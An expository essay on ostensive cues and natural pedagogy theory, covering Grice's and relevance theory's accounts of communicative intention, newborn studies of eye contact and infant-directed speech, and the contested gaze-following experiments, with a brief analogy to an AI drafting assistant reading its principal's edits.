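# Ostensive cues: how infants, and artificial assistants, can tell that an action is meant for them

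## What it is to be taught rather than merely to watch

An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact, that shows someone wants to communicate and with whom. Philosophers and linguists developed the idea mainly for communication between adults. Developmental psychologists then applied it to babies, who cannot yet follow speech but may still be able to tell when an adult is showing them something. Much of that research concerns natural pedagogy, a theory proposed by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. They hold that human communication is an adaptation for passing on general knowledge, and that infants are ready to receive such knowledge long before they can talk. Other researchers dispute the evidence and the idea that this readiness is inborn.

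Picture an adult who presses the top of a lamp with her forehead, so that the lamp lights up. She thinks she is alone, but a one-year-old happens to see her through an open door. Now picture the same adult with the child sitting opposite. She looks at the child, says hello, and presses the lamp with her forehead exactly as before. (Psychologists have staged scenes much like this one in the laboratory.)

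A child watching from the door as a woman lights a lamp with her forehead can conclude that pressing the lamp lights it and that the woman wanted it lit. The child can't tell why she used her forehead, though perhaps the woman's hands were cold. A child at the table can conclude the same things, but she also has to explain why the woman wanted her to see this. Using a hand would have shown more simply that pressing the lamp lights it, so perhaps the forehead is part of the lesson about how to work this kind of lamp.

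The woman's actions when she thinks she is alone are incidental behavior, which an observer can learn from even though she did not act to inform that observer. In the scene at the table, the child is the addressee, the person for whom the woman intends the act. An older brother watching from the sofa would be a bystander, and it is not obvious how much of the child's conclusion he may also draw.

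### Grice on meaning something

Descriptions of the difference usually start from the philosopher H. P. Grice's article *Meaning* (1957), which begins with two uses of the verb "mean". Someone who says that certain spots mean measles can't then add that the patient doesn't have measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. In the second case, a person meant something by the rings, and Grice asks what a person must intend in order to mean something in this way.

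Grice argues that meaning something takes more than intending an audience to believe it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe something, but he has not told the detective anything. So Grice adds that the person must also intend the audience to recognize this intention. Herod meets that condition when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, since he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. Grice still denies that Herod meant, in the nonnatural sense, that John was dead.

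Grice shows what is missing with a pair of cases. In one, I show Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X; in the other, I show him a drawing I have made of the same thing. The photograph would have made Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, but the drawing works only if he thinks I am informing him and not just doodling. Grice therefore concludes that a person means something by an act if they intend it to induce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention". He later widens "belief" to other effects, to cover requests, but the audience must have some control over the effect. For example, if a man blushed involuntarily whenever he recognized a certain grunt, the grunt would not mean anything for that reason alone.

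Suppose an adult shows a child how to light a lamp by touching it with his forehead. The child can see for herself that this works, whether or not the display was meant for her. But she can learn that it is the proper way to light the lamp only from the fact that the adult was showing her.

### Two intentions

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory from Grice's work, kept his first two conditions and gave them the names psychologists now use. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines the informative intention as the intention to inform an audience of something, and the communicative intention as the intention to inform the audience of that informative intention. *Relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996; first published in 1986) gives a fuller version based on what is "manifest" to a person, meaning what that person can represent mentally and accept as true.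 A communicator with an informative intention wants to make certain assumptions manifest, or more manifest, to the audience. If she also has a communicative intention, she wants it to be manifest to both of them that this aim is manifest to both.

Sperber and Wilson dropped Grice's remaining condition, that recognition of the intention must help convince the audience, because how much it helps varies by degrees. *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (Sperber and Wilson, 2015) takes up Grice's example of a person who answers an invitation to play squash by displaying her bandaged leg. The bandage is some evidence that she cannot play, and displaying it in reply is further evidence. If she displayed a leg in a plaster cast instead, the cast itself would provide nearly all the evidence.

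Another of their examples is very close to the lamp. Someone opens a bottle of champagne in front of you and says either "you can do this" or "you should do this". The demonstration alone proves the "can" claim, so Grice's condition rules it out as a case of meaning. It does not prove the "should" claim, so that one meets the condition. Yet the two acts are almost the same, and we would want a theory of teaching by demonstration to treat them together. The wider notion also covers acts of which nobody would ordinarily say "she meant that...". Sperber and Wilson accept this because they want to explain communication, not the English verb "mean".

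Informative and communicative intentions are easiest to tell apart when one is missing. A guest who would like another drink and quietly leaves his empty glass where his host will notice it has an informative intention but no communicative one. If he had simply forgotten the glass there, he would have neither, though the host would see the same thing. If he waves the glass at the host, he has both. Wilson and Sperber point out that waving the glass also lets the host draw a stronger conclusion. A host who just happens to notice the glass can infer that the guest might like a drink. If the guest waves it at him, the host can infer that the guest would like one. They explain this by the effort that attention takes. Someone who openly asks for my attention implies that what I find will be worth that effort, and I can use that as a premise.

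An attempt to inform someone can stay covert even after they see through it. In an example from *Relevance*, Mary leaves the pieces of her broken hair-drier lying around, hoping that Peter will mend it. Peter may well guess what she wants. But Mary has not asked, so he can leave it broken without refusing her, and if he mends it she owes him nothing. Peter has recognized her informative intention, but they have not communicated in the full sense, because the intention never came into the open between them.

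The reverse happens when a foreigner stops you in the street and speaks urgently in a language you don't know. You can be certain that she wants to tell you something and have no idea what it is. *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* (Csibra, 2010) builds its account of babies on this case. A communicator cannot have a communicative intention without an informative intention, since the first is about the second. Csibra argues that young children who seem to start an exchange with no message in mind are either just trying to get a response, which is not communication, or inviting the other person to enjoy an interaction, which is a message. But an audience can recognize the communicative intention before it knows the message. It then holds what Csibra calls a placeholder for the message and fills it in later, if it can.

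This ordering makes the baby's task much easier. Working out what someone wants to convey takes inference, because the evidence always leaves many possibilities open. An ostensive signal needs to indicate only that its source has something to convey, and to whom. That content is the same every time, so a fixed code can carry it, and Csibra thinks part of the code is innate. The baby must still connect the signal with the right later action, and Csibra expects place, timing and subject matter to narrow down the options.

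### Why it matters to a learner

We observe particular events involving particular objects, but a learner wants knowledge that will still hold next week and for other objects. This is the induction problem, and learners ordinarily deal with it by collecting many observations and looking for what stays constant. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, argue that communication offers a shortcut. If I point at two aeroplanes and tell you that aeroplanes fly, you learn something about aeroplanes in general. This can also happen without words. If I show you how to open a milk carton, you can learn how to open that kind of carton from a single demonstration, because I have already picked out the part that generalizes.

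The shortcut is most useful for actions that are cognitively opaque, meaning that someone watching cannot see what the parts are for or how they lead to the result. Much human tool use is opaque in this way. Csibra and Gergely speculate that the problem arose when early humans began using tools to make other tools. An onlooker would have seen a person carefully shaping an object with no evident use, and could not have told which strokes were essential. An expert who wanted the onlooker to learn could have drawn attention to those strokes.

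Learning from an open demonstration can still be difficult. In the champagne example, as Sperber and Wilson note, the demonstrator exaggerates each movement so that the learner can follow it, and the learner should not copy the exaggeration. If the demonstrator is left-handed, the learner should not copy that either. The learner has to work out which type of action this slightly odd performance stands for. Knowing that it is a demonstration changes the question the learner asks about each feature, but the learner can still answer it wrongly.

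Jacob and Gergely (2012), in *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy*, describe the change as one between two kinds of reasoning. An observer of an ordinary, instrumental action asks in the third person what the agent wants and believes, and expects her to choose a sensible means to her end. The addressee of a communicative action asks what the agent wants to convey to them that would be relevant enough to deserve attention. A child who reasons in the first way about someone lighting a lamp with her forehead can ignore the forehead as a clumsy substitute for a hand, while a child who reasons in the second way can take the clumsiness as a reason to think that the forehead matters.

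In the second case the child takes something on trust. Jacob and Gergely call a belief deferential when a person accepts it on the authority of the source, or because it passes for common knowledge, and may never understand why it is true. Adults hold many beliefs of this sort. Learning this way depends on teachers who know what they are doing and mean well, and a learner who defers to a mistaken teacher will acquire the mistake as readily as anything else.

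### The three claims of natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely propose that evolution has prepared human infants to be taught, and they divide this proposal into three claims.

Infants are sensitive to ostensive signals, which indicate that someone is addressing them, and they attend more to the source of such signals. Csibra and Gergely think that sensitivity to at least some of these signals is most likely innate, because infants may need to take what follows as communication in order to interpret it.

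The next claim is that infants develop referential expectations in ostensive contexts. Once an adult has addressed them, they expect her to indicate what she is communicating about. Since infants at this age do not understand words, she has to do this by pointing at a thing, holding it up or shifting her gaze towards it.

The last and most distinctive claim, the genericity assumption, is that infants are biased towards reading what an adult shows them in this way as "kind-relevant and generalizable". The child takes the lesson to be about lamps of this sort rather than this one lamp. Csibra and Gergely identify this claim as what separates their theory from accounts in which communication grows out of a motive to cooperate on shared goals.

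One claim could be true without the other, since a baby might love eye contact and draw no special conclusion from it. According to the attention account, the main rival to the theory, ostensive signals work only by raising attention, as any striking event would, and an alert child learns more. So evidence that infants like to look at faces that look back at them supports the claim about sensitivity but is little evidence for or against the genericity assumption.

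Csibra and Gergely claim that infants learn differently when someone addresses them, though children also learn by watching unprompted and by overhearing. They do not claim that all communication is teaching, since people also gossip, manipulate one another and pass on news of the moment. Infants' bias towards taking what an adult shows them as generally true can mislead them when the adult only meant to convey something about the here and now, and Csibra and Gergely blame this bias for a well-known error that infants make in a hiding game.

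Some animals teach in a sense. Adult meerkats give their pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions depending on how well the pups can handle them. But Csibra and Gergely know of no species other than humans whose members communicate general knowledge about kinds of things. They also think this practice exists in every human society, while many anthropologists consider teaching children a Western habit. By teaching, Csibra and Gergely mean things like a caretaker showing an infant how to do something, not schooling or verbal explanation, which they agree are rare in traditional societies. This broad definition makes universality easier to defend, but it leaves open how often infants in a given society actually get such demonstrations.

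An artificial assistant can face a problem much like the child's. A program that drafts letters for its principal, the person it acts for, receives the messages she addresses to it. It may also see which files she opens, which suggestions she ignores, and which sentences she rewrites. She may rewrite one of its sentences to show it how she wants such sentences to read from now on, or only to get this letter finished, and the edit looks the same either way.

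## Eye contact, infant-directed speech and timely response as signals of address

A one-year-old watching an adult light a lamp needs a way to tell whether she is doing it for him before he knows enough language to be told. Csibra thinks that evolution must have built in some of these signals, because otherwise a baby could not begin to learn how people communicate. Such a signal must show the baby unambiguously that he is the addressee, and newborns must be able to distinguish it from similar things. It must also make them turn towards its source, since the rest of the message will come from there. Csibra proposes that eye contact, infant-directed speech, and responses timed to the baby's own behavior all meet these criteria.

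### Eye contact

Eye contact clearly marks the addressee, because someone whose eyes meet yours is looking at you and not at the person next to you. Adults use a short look to check that the other person is ready to listen, and someone who deliberately avoids your eyes seems to be refusing the conversation. A long stare that leads to nothing soon becomes unpleasant, so Csibra counts only the short look as an ostensive signal.

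Batki and colleagues, whose study Csibra reviews, found that babies about 36 hours old prefer a face with open eyes to one with closed eyes. That may only show that newborns notice eyes. Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002), in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, tested whether they also notice where the eyes are looking. They let 17 babies, two to five days old, choose between a photograph of a face looking straight at them and one of a face looking to the side. None turned more often to the face looking away, an unusually consistent result for a study of newborns.

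Farroni (2006), in *Factors influencing newborns' preference for faces with eye contact*, replicated the preference, but only with upright faces and straight heads, and concluded that a fairly primitive mechanism may be responsible. Csibra points out that an upright face looking at the baby is the usual position for face-to-face exchange. He argues that familiarity doesn't explain why the face must be upright, because newborns see faces at all sorts of angles, and a mother's face is not normally upright to the baby she is breastfeeding.

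Human eyes have a dark iris in a large white area, and we judge gaze by finding the dark spot. In a photographic negative, a person looking to one side therefore seems to be looking to the other. If newborns are searching for eye contact, reversing light and dark should confuse them too. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, showed newborns a head shape containing three squares, placed like two eyes and a mouth, next to the same shape with the arrangement upside down. When the squares were black on a white head, the babies looked longer at the upright pattern. When they were white on a black head, the babies had no preference. The researchers then put a small black square inside each white one, like an iris, and the preference returned. The babies looked at the upright pattern an average of 17.3 times and at the other 12.1 times.

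A liking for patterns with more in the upper half, which some psychologists attribute to newborns, can't fully explain the result, because the upright pattern was equally top-heavy in every version. But the result doesn't show that the babies were responding to eye contact in particular. Farroni and colleagues allow that they may have been looking for the shadows that light from above casts around the eyes and mouth. The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* adds that reversing the contrast may make any pattern harder to make out, partly because people tend to see dark regions as figures. If so, the small black squares may have helped just by giving the babies something dark to see. To settle this, researchers would need to test whether reversed contrast also impairs newborns' perception of things other than faces.

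A direct gaze is also more symmetrical than a sideways one. Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues (2020), in *Premises of social cognition*, controlled for this with a "faraway" gaze, aimed just above the baby's eyes, which leaves equal amounts of white on both sides of the iris. They showed 32 newborns a 75-second video of a woman talking, with a direct gaze for half the babies and a faraway gaze for the other half. The direct group watched for about 59 seconds on average, and the faraway group for about 33. The babies then saw photographs of the woman and a stranger. Twelve of the 16 babies in the direct group looked longer at the woman, compared with six of 16 in the faraway group. The direct group may have recognized her just because they had watched her for nearly twice as long, but left-right symmetry doesn't explain why they watched for longer.

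Other results on recognition are mixed. In *Cues for Early Social Skills*, 10 of 12 newborns looked longer at a familiar woman who had talked to them with a direct gaze, and only 4 of 12 did so when she had looked aside. Farroni (2011), in *Direct gaze may modulate face recognition in newborns*, also found recognition only after a direct gaze, but the effect depended on which face the babies had seen. Not all babies prefer a direct gaze at birth. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* reports that, among infants at high risk for autism, most who preferred a direct gaze at four months had not preferred it at birth.

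Newborns can probably detect something very close to eye contact, and they turn towards it, but it is harder to say whether it means anything to them. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, attribute what newborns do to a mechanism below the cortex that draws attention to face-like things, while the cortical mechanisms that affect responses to eye contact develop considerably over the first four months. Csibra points out that an animal for which staring is a threat would also benefit from looking at staring faces. He replies that human babies enjoy eye contact. Between three and six months they smile less at an adult once she looks away, even if she keeps responding to them, and at five months they smile less if she shifts her gaze by just five degrees, to one of their ears. But these babies are months old, so we can't tell from their smiles what a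 two-day-old makes of a direct gaze.

### Infant-directed speech

If you hear a voice in the next room, you know that someone is talking but not to whom. Adults usually work this out from the words, such as their name, a greeting or a mention of something they have just done. Babies can't do this, and most of the speech they hear is meant for other people, especially in societies where infants spend their days among the extended family.

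Adults speak to babies more slowly and at a higher pitch, with larger swings in pitch and loudness. Researchers have suggested that this helps babies learn language, or calms or excites them. Csibra thinks its immediate function is to let babies know that the speech is for them. He notes that people slip into similar speech with dogs and foreigners, who also can't tell from the words that someone is addressing them. Mothers of four-month-olds may begin in a nearly normal voice and raise their pitch only if the baby doesn't respond.

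Cooper and Aslin (1990), cited by Csibra, found that two-day-old babies pay more attention to a stranger's infant-directed speech than to her adult-directed speech. With their own mother's voice, they prefer adult-directed speech. Csibra explains this by noting that babies in the womb mainly hear the melody of their mother talking to other adults. Newborns like both familiar speech and infant-directed speech, and when their mother speaks, the preference for the familiar is stronger. By one month the two preferences cancel out, and by four months babies prefer infant-directed speech from their mother too. Two-day-olds whose parents are deaf from birth also prefer infant-directed speech, which bears on whether the sensitivity is inherited or learned.

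Infant-directed speech therefore does well on two of the criteria, since newborns can discriminate it and turn towards it. It does less well as a mark of the addressee, because it shows that the speaker is talking to a baby but not which baby. A twin can hear the same voice when their mother is talking to the other twin, and would need another cue, such as her gaze, to know whom she meant.

### Responses that come at the right time

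Csibra imagines a prisoner in solitary confinement who hears tapping in the wall, which might be a message from another prisoner or might be mice. He can find out by knocking. If the tapping stops while he knocks and then starts again, someone is probably there, and each further exchange makes him surer. He doesn't yet know the code, but he knows the messages are for him because nobody else is knocking.

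The method marks the addressee well, but it is demanding for a newborn, who has to do something repeatedly and notice what follows. Sucking is one of the few things newborns do reliably. They pause while they feed, although they are neither full nor short of breath. Mothers tend to jiggle them during the pauses rather than while they suck, and sucking resumes after the jiggling stops, so mother and baby in effect take turns. In an experiment by Masataka, two-week-old babies paused more often when nobody responded to their pauses. Csibra suggests they may have been testing for a response, as the prisoner does, but they might have paused more for other reasons, such as a change in how the feeding was going.

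Csibra describes a 1985 experiment in which Murray and Trevarthen separated the timing of a mother's behavior from the behavior itself. Mothers and their babies, aged 6 to 12 weeks, saw and heard each other from different rooms over a video link. The researchers then replaced the live video of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session. The babies saw the same mother making the same faces and sounds, but her behavior no longer responded to theirs. They looked at her less, smiled less and frowned much more. Tiredness late in the session might also explain why they looked and smiled less, though it less obviously explains the frowning. Csibra cites several later studies that support the finding.

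Babies even respond this way to things that cannot communicate. John Watson found in 1972 that two-month-olds who had learned to move a mobile by kicking began to smile and coo at it. Csibra infers that the timing alone works as a signal, even if the baby is not sharing feelings with anyone. It is equally plausible that babies like making things happen, which both the mobile and the mother on the screen let them do. Watson thought the pleasure of control was not the full explanation, because smiling tends to keep another person responding. That is a reason for babies to have evolved to smile at whatever responds to them, but it doesn't show that they think a mobile has something to tell them.

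These signals usually come together. A mother looks into her baby's eyes, takes turns with him in play and says his name in a high voice. Csibra thinks this is how the name becomes a signal. Babies recognize the sound of their own name at about four and a half months, earlier than any other word, and from about six months they turn when someone calls it. At that age the name probably doesn't refer to anything for them. They have learned to associate it with eye contact and the other signals, so they take it as a call.

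Csibra thinks that babies refine the inborn signals through experience. At first, they treat two dark blobs near the top of an object as a face, and any high, slow voice as infant-directed speech. They later become more selective. A father's deep voice may not sound much like the inborn pattern, but if he speaks slowly while looking at the baby, the baby can learn that his voice counts too. Because the signals reach different senses, a child whose mother is blind can still rely on her voice and the timing of her responses.

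### The empty placeholder

Csibra's central claim is that babies who respond to these signals are recognizing communicative intentions. But a communicative intention is about another intention, so it seems the baby would have to know what an adult wants him to learn before he could recognize that she is communicating.

With Csibra's empty placeholder, the baby never has to grasp both intentions in full at the same moment. He registers that there is a message and works out its content later from what the adult does next. The signal can then be as simple as a doorbell, from which people learn that someone wants them but not why. If newborns respond to signals with this fixed meaning, they can recognize that someone is addressing them long before they understand anything that person conveys.

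The last step is the hardest to establish, because a baby might like eye contact without taking it to mean anything. Csibra considers several simpler explanations. He agrees that the signals raise attention but says that babies don't smile at a flash of light, which also gets their attention. He asks why babies would find the signals rewarding, since eye contact neither feeds nor protects them. He thinks bonding with parents can't be the reason, because babies also respond to strangers and to mobiles. And if the signals only showed that people were nearby, an upside-down face or a face looking elsewhere should work equally well.

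These replies work well against each explanation alone, but less well against a mixture in which natural selection gave babies a liking for lively, responsive people, who look after them and teach them, without giving babies any notion of what these people intend. Csibra accepts that the smiles and looks are not enough. For his claim to hold, babies must also try to fill the placeholder, for example by following the adult's gaze to see what she is communicating about. Researchers also disagree about whether babies do this because she has addressed them or only because they are more alert.

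### Code or inference

For Csibra, the baby decodes the signal that a message is coming and infers the message. Sperber and Wilson see less need for a code. A guest who waves his empty glass at his host uses no fixed signal. The host notices the glass because the guest has made it hard to ignore, and infers that he did so on purpose. In *Meaning as mentalization*, Forgács (2024) explains that an ostensive signal in relevance theory works by capturing attention, whereas natural pedagogy singles out particular signals that prompt babies to learn because they are ostensive. Csibra doesn't deny that people can infer ostension from the situation, but he regards the coded signals as a shortcut that matters most to someone who knows too little about situations to infer much from them.

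Michael Tomasello's account starts from cooperation. As Forgács summarizes it, a gesture gets its meaning from what two people are doing together and what both know they are attending to. Suppose a father and his daughter are putting blocks into a box and he points at a block on the floor. She understands that he wants it in the box, but if they had been building a tower, she would have understood the same gesture differently. Tomasello thinks infants become able to share goals in this way at around 9 to 12 months. Shared experience also seems to help babies understand what other people know. In a study by Moll and colleagues, 14-month-olds could tell which objects an adult had experience with after watching her handle them with someone else, but only if the babies had themselves taken part in a similar interaction.

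The girl may well need both eye contact and the shared game. She could not learn from eye contact alone what to do with the block, and if her father never looked up, she could not tell from the game that he was pointing for her benefit. The real disagreement between the accounts is about which comes first in development. The newborn studies favor Csibra here, since they show that babies are sensitive to the signals many months before they can share a goal. But Tomasello can accept this and still say that communication proper begins only with cooperation.

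Another worry is that recognizing a communicative intention may be too complicated for a baby. Jacob, in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, counts the levels involved on Sperber and Wilson's definition. The baby would have to represent that his mother intends that he recognize that she intends that he believe something about the lamp, which is four mental states, each inside the one before. Jacob thinks natural pedagogy avoids the problem by replacing this with simpler abilities, chiefly a disposition to take certain signals automatically as cues that an adult wants to show the baby something relevant. Forgács says the theory sidesteps the question of mindreading. If they are right, the theory is more plausible as psychology, but it is less clear that "recognizing an intention" is the right description of what the baby does.

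### When the message is for someone else

A signal that an action is meant for the infant doesn't help the infant understand other people's conversations, and Csibra thinks that infants at first recognize communicative intentions only when they are being addressed. By about their first birthday, they also seem to recognize some communicative intentions directed at others.

Cheung, Xiao and Lai (2012), in *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, seated two women behind a stage with a toy lion and a toy pig on it. One woman spoke Japanese, which the babies, who came from Cantonese-speaking families, didn't understand, and then the other woman took one of the toys. After three rounds, the speaker sat alone and reached for either the same toy or the other one. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and these babies looked for 29.0 seconds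 on average when she took the other toy and 17.8 seconds when she took the same one. Apparently they thought she had told her companion which toy she wanted.

Other babies saw the woman clap instead of speaking, and they too looked longer when she took the other toy (24.0 seconds against 15.9). But when she read the same Japanese aloud from a book, or kept silent, which toy she took made no difference to how long the babies looked. So they did not treat all speech as communication. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the book explained why she was talking, while the babies had no explanation for the clapping other than communication.

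The two women never looked at each other, so the babies had no eye contact to go by. That looks more like Sperber and Wilson's inference from context than like a code, although it doesn't count against Csibra's view of how babies start out when they are much younger. The evidence is fairly thin. Each group had 16 to 18 babies, and the researchers discarded the data of 47 of the 117 they tested, mostly because of crying, fussing or disagreement between the observers who timed the looking. The researchers also consider whether the babies merely expected people who communicate to have the same goals, but they think the babies must have connected the speaking or clapping with the reach that came straight after it.

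Cheung and colleagues also describe a study by Gräfenhain and others in which 14-month-olds saw an adult point out a hiding place to someone else and used the gesture to find the object themselves. The older brother on the sofa can therefore learn from a message that is not for him. But to find a hidden toy, he only needs to know where the adult was pointing. He could do that without taking her way of lighting a lamp as a lesson for him.

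### An intention, or just more to come

Csibra's 2010 paper ends with an open question about how babies understand eye contact. They might take it to show that an adult has an intention they should recognize, or they might simply expect that something worth noticing usually follows, as we expect someone at the door when we hear a key in the lock. In either case, a baby would look at the adult, watch what she did next and learn from it. Csibra knew of no study that told the two explanations apart, and he called the first, which he favored, a plausible hypothesis.

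Csibra rejects two quick objections to the idea that babies recognize communicative intentions. One is that a baby who recognizes an intention must be aware of doing so, but adults often respond to eye contact without noticing it. The other is that babies have no concept of a communicative intention. Csibra thinks they can have a limited one, which applies only when someone is communicating with them.

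An experiment could separate the two readings by having something interesting happen just after an adult looks at a baby, where he would expect it but plainly not because of anything she did. Suppose she looks at him and says hello, and then a draught blows a toy off the table beside her. If the baby expects only that something informative will follow, the falling toy should meet that expectation, but if he thinks she has something to show him, he should still be waiting for it.

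## Whether infants follow a gaze because they are addressed or because they are alert

When an adult turns to look at a toy, a six-month-old watching her will often look at the toy too. Psychologists call this gaze following. Csibra thinks it serves communication and comes from the baby's referential expectation. In his view, once the adult has made eye contact with the baby, the baby interprets her turning towards the toy as a sign of what her message is about.

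On the attention account, eye contact only makes the infant watch the adult more closely, so he notices where she turns. Anything else that held his attention as firmly should work just as well.

To decide between these explanations, researchers have to compare an ostensive signal with an event that merely gets attention. According to *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants*, eye contact, the baby's own name and a lilting voice have little in common as sights and sounds, but all make the recipient feel addressed and expect the person giving the signal to communicate something. A flash of light may get as much attention without making anyone feel addressed. It is hard to find an event that interests babies as much as eye contact does but doesn't seem to be meant for them.

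### Eye contact, a cartoon and two hellos

Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed six-month-olds videos of a woman sitting at a table with a toy on either side of her. She looked down for two seconds, and then something drew attention to her head for two seconds. She then turned to one of the toys and kept looking at it. Each baby watched six of these videos while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze.

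Ten babies saw the woman look up into the camera and raise her eyebrows before she turned. Another ten saw her keep her eyes down while a colorful moving cartoon appeared over her head. Twenty more saw the cartoon and heard a woman say "Hello", half in the lilting tone people use with babies and half in a flat tone. The two greetings were equally long and loud.

To score a baby's gaze following, the researchers noted which toy he looked at first when his eyes left the woman's head. His score is (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of trials in which he looked first at the toy she looked at, and *i* is the number in which he looked first at the other one. A baby who looked first at her toy four times and at the other toy twice would score (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. A baby who always followed her gaze would score 1, and one who ignored its direction would score around zero.

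The babies who had seen the woman look up followed her gaze, with an average score well above zero (*t* = 4.11, where *t* compares the average with the variation among the babies). So did the babies who heard the lilting hello (*t* = 3.00). The scores of the babies who saw only the cartoon, or heard the flat hello, did not differ reliably from zero. When Senju and Csibra compared the groups directly, babies followed her gaze more after eye contact than after the cartoon (*p* = 0.013), and more after the lilting hello than after the flat one (*p* = 0.028).

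The cartoon held the babies' attention about as well as the woman's gaze did. They looked at her head for an average of 1.61 seconds while she looked at them and 1.54 seconds while the cartoon covered it, compared with just over a second beforehand. The babies saw identical pictures with both hellos, so only the voice can explain the difference. But a lilting voice may also be more exciting than a flat one, even when the two match in length and volume.

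Goats, ravens and apes also follow gaze. An animal can find food or notice danger by looking where another animal is looking, whether or not the other one wants it to look. Human babies could benefit in the same way. So if they follow a gaze only after someone has addressed them, Senju and Csibra argue, they are probably using it to find out what that person is communicating about.

This argument depends on babies not following a gaze when nobody has addressed them, and the experiment gives only weak evidence of that. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is *t* divided by the square root of the number of babies. For the ten babies who saw eye contact, that is 4.11 / √10, or 1.30, which is very large. With only ten babies, *d* must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would probably have missed a modest tendency to follow the woman's gaze among the babies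 who saw the cartoon.

### A woman who shivers

Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, replaced the cartoon with something the woman did herself. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of actresses at a table with two toys, and each baby saw all five versions four times. Before turning to a toy, the actress looked up at the baby, nodded while looking at the baby, nodded with her eyes down, shivered with her eyes down (shaking her head rapidly from side to side), or did nothing. The researchers included nodding because mothers nod at their babies and may mean something by it. A shiver catches the eye, but people don't ordinarily use it to address anyone.

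The babies followed the actress's gaze both after she looked at them and after she shivered, and the results were almost the same (*t* = 2.156 after direct gaze and 2.045 after shivering). If babies followed a gaze only after an ostensive signal, they should not have followed it after the shivering. The results for both kinds of nodding just missed significance. When the actress did nothing first, the babies did not follow her gaze, and they had also spent less time looking at her head, about 1.2 seconds compared with about 1.5 in every other version.

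Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false". They think babies follow the gaze of anyone whose behavior has caught their attention, whether or not that person means to communicate. They also thought the cartoon in the 2008 experiment may have drawn attention away from the woman by covering her face, and that its sudden disappearance may have confused the babies. They suggested that briefly lighting her face with a spotlight would be a fairer non-social comparison.

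### The reply

Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, including Senju, replied within a month in *For the record*. They first posted the reply on the journal's website. The journal later removed it, and a blog on cognition and culture republished it.

They began with the effect sizes. Szufnarowska and colleagues reported a *d* of 0.94 for direct gaze. But when researchers compare a single group with zero, *d* is *t* / √*n*, which here is 2.156 / √22, or 0.46. The published figure seems to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups, 2*t* / √*df*, where *df* is 21. It is about twice the correct value, so an effect just short of medium appears large.

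Correcting the mistake doesn't change the significance tests, and it lowers the *d* for shivering just as much, from 0.89 to 0.44. So the correction doesn't help distinguish the effect of eye contact from that of shivering. It does show how much weaker gaze following was than in 2008, when the *d* for eye contact was 1.30 by the same formula.

Csibra and colleagues also pointed out that the 2014 tests were one-tailed. A one-tailed test looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, so a smaller difference counts as significant. By the two-tailed standard of the 2008 study, the *p* value for shivering doubles from 0.027 to 0.054, just over the usual limit of 0.05, leaving only direct gaze with a significant effect on gaze following. Csibra and colleagues remark that this replicates their own result. But to show that babies follow a gaze more after eye contact than after a shiver,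 researchers would have to compare the two directly, and the effects are nearly the same size, at 0.46 and 0.44.

Another objection is that every baby in the 2014 study saw every version, so a baby who had just watched one actress look at him may have assumed that the next one was addressing him too, even if she only shivered. Senju and Csibra had used separate groups to avoid this. The worry is reasonable, though it isn't obvious why the effect would carry over to the actress who shivered and not to the one who did nothing.

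The babies also looked at the actress's head for at least a quarter of a second less when she did nothing, so they may have missed her turn. Their failure to follow her is therefore weak evidence about what babies do when they see someone turn without any signal. But then the reply can't also count the difference between eye contact and doing nothing as a replication, because the babies' looking times could explain that too. The most important comparison for the theory is between eye contact and shivering, and in those two conditions the babies looked at the head for about equally long.

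The most serious charge against Szufnarowska and colleagues is that they never say what they mean by "attention". If they mean where the babies' eyes are pointing, Senju and Csibra had already measured that and found no difference between eye contact and the cartoon. If they mean a hidden state, someone has to measure it separately from gaze following. Otherwise, "attention-grabbing" may just be a label for whatever makes babies follow a gaze, which can't explain why they follow it. Szufnarowska and colleagues cite models in which infants learn to follow gaze because it leads them to interesting sights, but Csibra and colleagues reply that one of these models contains no mechanism of attention, only rules about where the infant looks.

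Defenders of natural pedagogy could fall into the same circular reasoning. They might say that the babies took the shiver as a message because such odd behavior needs an explanation. The one-year-olds in Cheung and colleagues' experiment seem to have treated clapping as communication in much the same way. An ostensive signal would then be anything that makes babies follow a gaze. Csibra's account avoids this by naming the signals in advance, and shivering is not one of them.

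The reply deals better with the suggestion that the cartoon confused the babies. Those who heard the lilting hello saw the same cartoon appear and disappear, and it didn't stop them from following the woman's gaze. The cartoon might still have distracted the babies from the woman until a friendly voice drew their attention back to her.

### Larger samples and other places

Gustaf Gredebäck and Christine Fawcett, who worked on the shivering study, returned to the question with Astor in a 2018 paper. They tested 94 six-month-olds, showing different versions to different babies. The babies followed the woman's gaze whether or not she gave signs that she meant to communicate, and even when she did nothing beforehand.

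Each baby saw only one version, so the effect of eye contact could not carry over to the others. The study also had more babies, but they were divided among several versions, so each group was much smaller than 94. The study doesn't answer the objection that nobody has defined attention, but it makes that objection less important. If babies follow a gaze when nothing has happened to catch their attention, they need neither an ostensive signal nor a striking event. That counts against both the view that babies follow only when someone has addressed them and the earlier conclusion of Szufnarowska and colleagues that something must catch their attention first.

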